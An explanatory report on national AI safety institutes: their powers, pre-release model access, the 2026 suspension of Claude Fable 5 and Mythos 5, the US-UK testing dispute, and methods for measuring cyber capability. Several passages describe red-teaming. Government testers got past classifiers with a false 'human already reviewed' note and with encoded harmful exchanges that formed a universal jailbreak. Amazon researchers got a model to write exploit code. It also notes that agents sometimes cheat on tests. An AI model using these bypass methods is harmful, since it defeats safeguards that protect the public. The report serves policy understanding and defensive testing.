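# National AI safety institutes: model evaluation, traceability, guardrails and information-sharing in a crisis

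## What national AI safety institutes are and what they may do

A national AI safety institute is a government body that mainly does technical work on the risks of advanced AI, especially testing models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024, and by late 2026 more than a dozen governments had an institute or something close to one. Most of these bodies can examine a model and report what they find, but they cannot license it, fine its developer or keep it off the market.

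### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before 2023, the companies that built the most capable models also judged whether those models were safe. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that developers ran tests but had no standard approach to their quality and consistency. Officials therefore had no sound way to compare safety reports from different companies.

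Some tests also require classified information, which only authorised government bodies may handle. For example, judging whether a model's advice on a pathogen would really help an attacker depends partly on classified facts about weapons. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that the institutes have national security information that the developers lack. Granados Hernández adds that governments outside the United States have become more reluctant since 2023 to depend on either classified American assessments or the companies' own claims.

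Britain gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That is a mission to inform a government, and the design of the early institutes suits it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the British, American and Japanese bodies and finds that all three are technical institutions inside government, have a clear mandate for advanced AI rather than AI in general, and have no regulatory powers. Testing is their core work. They also do research, help write standards and connect governments with industry.

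The lack of powers has advantages. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, suggests that it may explain why the institutes escaped much of the usual bureaucracy, and the British one did recruit researchers from leading AI companies. The main drawback is that an institute that cannot demand access has to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it tests, and critics fear for its impartiality. In Britain, access still depends on the developers' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The power to compel access would reduce that dependence, but it would also make an institute more like a regulator.

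### Some terms

An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. The tester may want to know the most the model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network, or how much effort it takes to get past its guardrails. A guardrail is a measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour. Examples include training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and adding a filter that blocks the answers. Official documents often call guardrails "safeguards".

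An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person acts on it, but an agent can do the damage itself. When that happens, investigators need traceability, the ability to establish which model, agent and operator produced an output or action. An operator is an organisation that develops, deploys or hosts an AI system, or runs a service that the system affects. Both the company that trained an agent and a hospital whose computers the agent disrupted are therefore operators, though a law that puts duties on "operators" may apply to only one of them.

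Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can try to remove its guardrails. The developer cannot recall the copies. This loss of control matters more as open-weight models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

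### Ten bodies compared

The British and American rows below describe the position in late 2026. The rows for the other national institutes show the parent body and powers each government chose when it set up its institute.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Legal powers over developers | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: AI Security Institute | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, until the government broke it up in July 2026 | None | Testing frontier models, often before release; research on guardrails and control |
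| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | None | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assessing foreign models; voluntary standards |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Guides to testing; standards |
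| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | Research on testing methods and safe model design |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None | Risk evaluation; safety and policy research |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Funding and carrying out safety research |
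| France: INESIA | 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | None | Coordinating the evaluation work of existing state bodies |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | A network of research projects at universities and other partners |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | Testing and monitoring advanced AI; advising existing regulators |
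| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information and impose sanctions | Enforcing the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models; evaluation |

The institutes' founding dates are not always clear. In October 2024, Iyer counted France and Canada among seven jurisdictions with some version of an institute, though neither had yet launched its current body. The International Network, a group of institutes, launched in 2024 with Australia as a founding member, a year before Australia announced its own institute. Since then, according to Granados Hernández, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes.

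The EU AI Office differs from the national institutes in that it is primarily a regulator. Its AI safety unit does much the same work as a national institute, but the Office has a legal right to information that the other bodies have to ask for. IAPS left it out of the "first wave" for this reason. Claims that "the institutes" can require something of a developer are usually true only of the AI Office.

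Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, merged the science and technology department with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department. At the end of November 2026, the British institute's website still named the old science and technology department as its parent, while the Cabinet Office was issuing the government's main announcements about the institute.

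### From safety to security, and from AI to SI

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry.

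The list of harms became narrower, but the technical programme changed less than the name might suggest. The institute still works on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, and on control, which means limiting the damage if it does not. It has also published a large study of how AI models persuade people, a topic largely outside security in the narrow sense. It has over 100 technical staff and, by Granados Hernández's count, has evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

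The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name change and a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, an abbreviation Canada's institute also uses). The centre stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff. Lutnick had already described the approach in a speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*: "we're not going to regulate it."

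The emphasis shifted in 2025. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its tasks included looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task is advocacy, which is an odd fit with neutral measurement.

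The latest change was almost entirely in name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The legal definition stayed the same for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word the CAISI tasks that SSTI, which follows American innovation policy, reprinted in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Some federal agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) found in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

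Larger changes came in 2026, although the written mandate stayed the same. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed anonymous accounts that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is probably too broad. The centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the first accounts of the halt. In October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the centre. NIST is also taking public comments until February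 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that a model gives its user. The centre seems to have stopped publishing reports on the leading American models, which outsiders most need to judge the developers' claims.

The US centre's chain of command has also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a similar informal arrangement. It also reported that critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has had no permanent director since the summer. The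 British institute has also had close ties to the top of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Unlike the US centre, the British institute still publishes evaluations of leading models.

### Testing, rule-making, enforcement and emergency response

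Most countries give jobs such as approving a model and policing a company to different bodies, but news reports often attribute them to a safety institute.

If an institute finds that a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water utility, its formal role may end once it has told the developer and its own government. Legislatures and ministries make the rules on whether a company may release such a model. Standards bodies also write technical norms, but these bind nobody until a law or a contract adopts them. Institutes do influence standards. NIST, the parent of the American centre, helps industry write voluntary ones, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised the AI Security Institute a significant role in shaping how governments understand them.

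A rule needs someone to enforce it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, drew a comparison with child labour in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors. In a modern case, Trump asked US AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

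One agency can do several of these jobs. The Associated Press points to the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. CAISSI does only the equivalent of the crash tests, and it cannot require developers to hand over their models.

Emergency response starts when harm is already under way and hours matter. It falls mainly to the companies that run the systems and to cybersecurity agencies, the police and other emergency authorities. An institute can help them understand how a model behaves, but it has no power to order a shutdown. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives an example of this division of work. The AI Security Institute was testing the latest models. Ministers were considering whether to change a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses come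 to light, which would need Parliament's consent. The National Cyber Security Centre, which handles major cyber-attacks, was working with the institute on how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. The government expects that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it has prepared for.

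## How institutes get access to models and what follows from a finding

Most institutes cannot demand access to a model, so testing usually starts with an agreement. The developer gives the institute access, often before release, and uses the findings to decide whether to release the model as planned, fix it first or hold it back. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. It barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, pressed OpenAI to limit the release of others, and for a time asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers.

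### What testers get to see

An institute that can use only the public version of a model is in much the same position as an attacker. It can see whether a request works but often can't tell why. Developers can offer several deeper kinds of access.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the released product behaves, with its guardrails on | Whether the model itself or a separate filter blocked a request |
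| Early version | Which problems the developer can still fix before release | Whether the final version behaves the same way |
| Guardrails switched off | Roughly the most the model can do | How hard it is to get past the guardrails |
| Reasoning text | How the model reached an answer, and where it went wrong | Whether the text reflects everything that influenced the answer |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and what it can do after further training | How the developer's own filters and monitoring would perform |

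Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes deep access in practice. The company gave the American and British institutes several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of defence. They also saw scores from Anthropic's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The scores made the search for an attack much faster because testers could tell whether a reworded request came closer to getting through, while an ordinary attacker learns only that it was blocked. Anthropic also shared documents on how the guardrails worked, where they had known weaknesses and exactly which requests they should block.

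An institute that breaks guardrails with this much help has found a weakness that a patient or lucky outsider might find later, though it has not shown that an outsider could do the same.

The unprotected version also helps testers measure what a model can do. If a guarded model gives poor advice about a pathogen, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the guardrails are limiting its answer. Testing without guardrails gives a result closer to the model's real ability, though such tests need careful containment.

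Time and information limit testers too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. To assess how well the model could do AI research, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outside tester with this kind of access can notice inconsistencies in the company's account but can check only a few of the numbers.

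Institutes can download the weights of open-weight models like anyone else. Developers of closed models rarely hand theirs over, partly because a copy on a government's computers would give thieves a second target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (reported in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

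### Voluntary agreements, an executive order and EU law

Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements, and until June 2026 the American centre did too. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American centre test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some frontier companies.

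President Trump added another route on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, a classified benchmark tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

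The order's 30-day window for government access comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its general release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 31 March and to the public in May, the government could have it from 1 March. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* incorrectly describes the order as asking for models 30 days before general release.

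On paper the arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a basis for compulsory licensing. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA run the process, and they need only consult NIST, the parent of the civilian testing centre. The Center for AI Safety relayed reports that some officials had wanted the traditional security agencies in charge. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

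*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework before the White House finished it in August. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret. The framework itself is not classified, but the administration had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

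In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (large-scale harm across the EU), the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk,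 or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these measures "requests", a developer that ignores one or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, a developer does not need the Office's approval before it releases a model. The duties also apply to models on the EU market, so the Office probably has no authority over a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

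### What findings have changed

The best-documented result of an institute's finding is that the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic reported in 2025 that government testers got past its classifiers with a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic restructured its guardrails in response, because a patch for one encoding would have left similar attacks open. The testers found some of these weaknesses before release and others afterwards. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, although it does admit to some serious failures.

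Delays are harder to connect to a particular finding. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the Trump administration. The models still came out, but the government influenced who got them first.

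The government had gone further with Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order in fact covered two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong guardrails and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's guardrails. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

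Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around the guardrails. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that invoked export controls. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

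Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, tested the old and new guardrails. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

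The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. This ended an 18-day standoff, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

So the most drastic decision about a model in 2026 does not seem to have started with an institute's finding. Another company found the problem, the Commerce Department acted, and the government's testers helped check the repair. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But the Center for AI Safety fairly points out that Anthropic had judged the version without strong guardrails too risky for the public, so an easy way round those guardrails could expose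 what it had meant to withhold. Amazon's technique apparently did not do that, but officials may not have known this on 12 June.

The legal basis was also shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit. Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that was due to create the category for model weights.

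On the day the government lifted the ban, Anthropic promised it earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' guardrails. It also offered technical staff and computing power for the tests. The company correctly described this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but the timing makes it hard to say how voluntary the offer was.

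### The dispute over British access

The British institute had helped to test Fable 5. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. METR, a private organisation, had already been given ten days with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

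Politico reported an explanation on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the request reportedly also applied to three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

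A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable argument for a short wait, since if a model can find unknown flaws in government software, the government has reason to fix them first. The argument is much weaker once a model is on public sale. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But the British institute had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June, so either the Americans had gone first that time or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

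On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Telegraph's story came 17 days after Politico's, but the institute had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for more than a month. The reversal did not oblige anyone to share models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that American developers can give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration.

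News broke the next day that three CAISSI officials were to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters, citing The Information, added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Cairncross's office had also made the request about British testers, so he would help run American testing while having a say in whether an allied government could do its own.

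### Voluntary tests, statutory powers and independent testers

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to what it has already achieved. The James Madison Institute takes up a proposal that developers share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and respond through existing channels, without a new law. The think tank warns that later administrations will use a regulatory choke point, however well meant, as a tool of political power. Voluntary cooperation may also produce better tests. A law could require a company to hand over a model and documents, but it would be hard to mandate the daily contact with engineers that Anthropic described.

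The events of 2026 weaken this case. A request from one White House office interrupted British testing, creating a choke point without any new law. The conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order actually set up an involuntary approval system, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a formal approval system would need a basis in statute, and courts would quickly block one that lacked it. But if a company gives in to informal pressure, the question may never reach a court.

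Anthropic wants a statute. When it complied with the June directive, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the suspension on similar grounds, because it came after release and did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds. A statute could set those thresholds in advance and bind companies that would rather not take part. Political misuse remains a worry, but the government already blocks models on an improvised legal basis, which seems at least as open to misuse as a published procedure.

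A statute would help Britain less. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to make an American company hand over a model the company does not yet sell there, especially if the American government had asked the company not to. A legal power also does not guarantee openness. The EU's AI Office has to protect trade secrets in what it obtains, and an American statute could leave the benchmarks classified.

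Independent testers could address some of the conflicts of interest. The US government has an interest in its own AI companies' success and uses their models for defence, and the NSA both sets the cyber benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also has contracts with the centres, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", because outsiders cannot currently check why one company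 gets early access and another does not.

Private testers such as METR do not answer to a government, but they depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which removed one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Testers based permanently inside a company could follow how it trains and uses its models, which is hardly possible in ten days of access through an interface. However, they would still need the company's consent to be there, and the company could attach conditions to what they publish. They also could not order a company to do anything, and would not automatically get the classified information that government testers can use.

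In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as a discussion draft in July 2026. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. In October, the British government planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Butcher describes them, they would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give the AI Security Institute a right to test models.

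## How an institute measures what a model can do

Once an institute has access to a model, it can run a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The testers choose a harm that worries them, turn it into tasks, measure how well people do the same tasks, and build a safe environment for running the model. They then run the model several times, score the runs, and estimate how much of the result could be chance. The final score depends on all of these choices, and a larger computing budget alone can raise it several times over.

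Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a lot about its cyber tests, so they are the easiest to follow from start to finish. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was new at the time. The model took over a simulated company network without human help, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

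Testers need a specific scenario to measure whether AI could help hackers. For example, an attacker who has already broken into a company's network might tell a model to take over the rest of it. The model would have to map the network, find weak points, write code that exploits them and move from one machine to the next.

Testers can examine these skills one at a time. In a capture-the-flag task, the model breaks into a small target system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks and grades them by the experience a person would need. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three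 to ten years, and 8 need an expert with at least ten.

A real attack involves dozens of steps, and a model that can do each step may still lose track of the overall attack. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks with weaknesses that form a path from first access to a final target. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

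Success rates mean little unless the testers know how hard the tasks are for people. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more and matter most for judging the newest models.

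### The test environment

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software it wrote and made freely available in May 2024. A tester can use Inspect to set up a task with many steps, run different models on it, score the results and keep a log of what each model did. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Other governments' testers use Inspect, and METR has built its own platform on top of it. Shared software makes it easier for two institutes to repeat each other's tests, although they can still choose different settings.

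A serious testing programme needs much more than this. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the equipment, which it divides into five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework, which has to give repeatable results and work with models from different companies.
- Isolate: containment for the code that agents run, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect: the link between researchers and the model companies, which keeps records of use and controls spending.
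- Run: the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale: supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models.

Isolation matters a great deal in cyber tests because testers ask a model to break into computer systems. AISI runs its agents in virtual machines, simulated computers meant to keep them away from the institute's other systems. It ran seven models 122 times this way in an exercise that compared an old range with a new one.

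### Bringing out the model's best performance

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, poor tools or too little time. Elicitation means ruling out the second kind of explanation. It usually starts with the guardrails, which can stop a model from attempting a task. In their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) switched off the separate safety systems around the American models. Kimi K3's own guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

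Testers then work on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. AISI spent two weeks improving one agent's instructions, tools and structure for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 review of two years of testing. With no change to the model itself, the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the agent needed only about 13% of the earlier computing budget to reach a 25% success rate.

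That budget is now probably the most important setting. Testers count it in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The count normally includes what a model reads as well as what it writes, so an agent that rereads a long record of its work at every step uses up its budget quickly.

Until late 2025, a small token budget made little difference to results, because agents soon got stuck and extra tokens mostly prolonged failed attempts. This had changed by March 2026, when AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* appeared. AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models with much larger token budgets than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of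 a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out to about five points per doubling.

The tests are inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Ranges cost more, at roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

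In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger token budgets also help outside cyber. They gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, let them submit repeated answers and summarised the older parts of long sessions so that the models could keep working. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, but they used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, a rise from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

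The measured gain from a larger token budget can depend heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budgets in common use on the same two benchmarks, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, and found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

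AISI recommends that testers publish a curve showing the success rate at each token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. No model had completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have suggested that none of them could.

The feedback a model gets during a test also affects its score. In AISI's cyber tests, the agent learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints along the way. This feedback is fairly realistic, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it is less realistic for questions that have no answer key in real life. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when they did not.

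### Scoring

A computer can score a capture-the-flag task, because the flag is either right or wrong. On a cyber range, testers also record how many steps the agent completed, which distinguishes an agent that failed at the last step from one that never got started.

Testers still need to read the records of test runs. An agent may fail because it refused the task or had a broken tool, and such a failure reveals little about its ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI checked 6,390 records for these problems. Successes can also be misleading, since agents sometimes cheat.

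### How much could be luck?

The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 60%, but with only ten attempts, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

A standard way to show this is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true success rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors of what one would expect. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, then:

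centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

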